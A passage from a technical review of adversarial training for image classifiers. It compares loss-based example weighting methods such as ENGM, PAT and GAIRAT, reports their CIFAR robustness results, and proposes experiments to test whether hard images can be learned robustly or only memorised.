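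These results support giving less weight to examples with extreme gradients. Many of those examples are probably hard images, but gradient length also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The experiments do not show which images had their gradients limited by ENGM.

Exact ENGM takes about 8.5 times as long per update as the usual optimiser, because it needs a separate backward pass for each example. A faster version estimates the length of each example's gradient from the gradient with respect to the image, then uses the result as an ordinary loss weight. It reached 48.06% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 25% longer than the usual optimiser.

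### Weights that fall with the loss

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reverses the sign of the exponent in the worst-case weighting formula. An example with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to e^(−βℓ), so high-loss examples count for less.

Their method, PAT, also replaces PGD with an attack that starts from random noise instead of the original image and takes 100 steps that combine the gradient with more noise. The attack penalizes Euclidean distance instead of imposing a hard perturbation radius.

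PAT also has a different goal, which is to increase probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random perturbation leaves the prediction correct. In the theory behind it, the attack samples many perturbations of one image and draws those with high loss more often, and the weights exactly cancel this bias. With enough samples, the update becomes the average gradient over random noise. PAT would then be a form of noise augmentation, which Goodfellow and colleagues found gave almost no protection against attacks.

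In practice, PAT uses only one perturbation per image, so it weights different images against each other. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large exponent would put nearly all the weight on the easiest ones. They set the exponent, β, to 0.001, which makes the weights almost equal. An image whose true class has a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.7% less weight than one with a probability close to 1.

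Compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PAT raised accuracy under the largest random perturbations from 77.03% to 80.62% but lowered accuracy against PGD-20 from 45.80% to 32.53%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the weights alone, with ordinary PGD as the training attack, accuracy against PGD-20 went from 45.80% to 45.81% on that network and from 24.04% to 22.74% on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The weights are so close to equal that the larger change is more likely to be variation between runs. PAT's results are therefore little evidence on whether hard images should count for less.

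### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides believe that images contribute unequally to robustness and that a network will not learn all of them equally well in a normal training run. They disagree about whether a network can learn the hard ones robustly. If it can, giving them extra weight should help it resist attacks on similar test images, but if it can only memorise them, the extra weight speeds up the memorising.

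In the MART experiments, robustness dropped sharply when misclassified images stayed in training without perturbations, while in the DPLS paper it rose when hard images were removed from the training set. These results conflict less than they seem to, because clean versions of hard images may teach the network fragile features. Keeping hard images unperturbed could therefore be worse than either perturbing or removing them.

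Yu and colleagues found that removing images with small losses prevented robust overfitting, which also appears to contradict the DPLS paper. But they sorted images by current loss, and a hard image has a small loss once a network has memorised it. Their small-loss group may therefore have included many images that had been hard earlier.

Both sides could also be right about different images. GAIRAT's argument is strongest for images close to the boundary, while the evidence of memorisation concerns images that networks get wrong throughout training. GAIRAT's formula gives its highest weights to both. A better rule might give more weight to images near the boundary and less to those that networks keep getting wrong.

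To distinguish between the two views, researchers could first measure which images networks can learn to classify robustly. They could divide the training set into ten parts, adversarially train several networks on every combination of nine, and attack the images in the remaining part. A hard image must share robust features with other images if some networks classify it correctly under attack without having trained on it, and probably does not if every network gets it wrong.

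They could then train new networks with one of these groups weighted at zero, half, one or two times the normal value, and do the same with a random group of equal size. The attack and the total weight should stay fixed, and each setting needs its own learning rate. They should choose checkpoints by testing them with a strong attack on held-out images, and use AutoAttack for the final test.

If even the images that every network got wrong deserve more weight, doubling their weight should raise robust accuracy on the test set. If networks can only memorise these images, doubling their weight should raise robust accuracy only on those training images, and removing them should raise it on the test set. Repeating the experiment at a radius of 2/255 would show whether the problem is the images themselves or a radius that is too large for them. Mislabelled images should still be harmful at the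 smaller radius, but training on images whose features are merely fragile should start to help.
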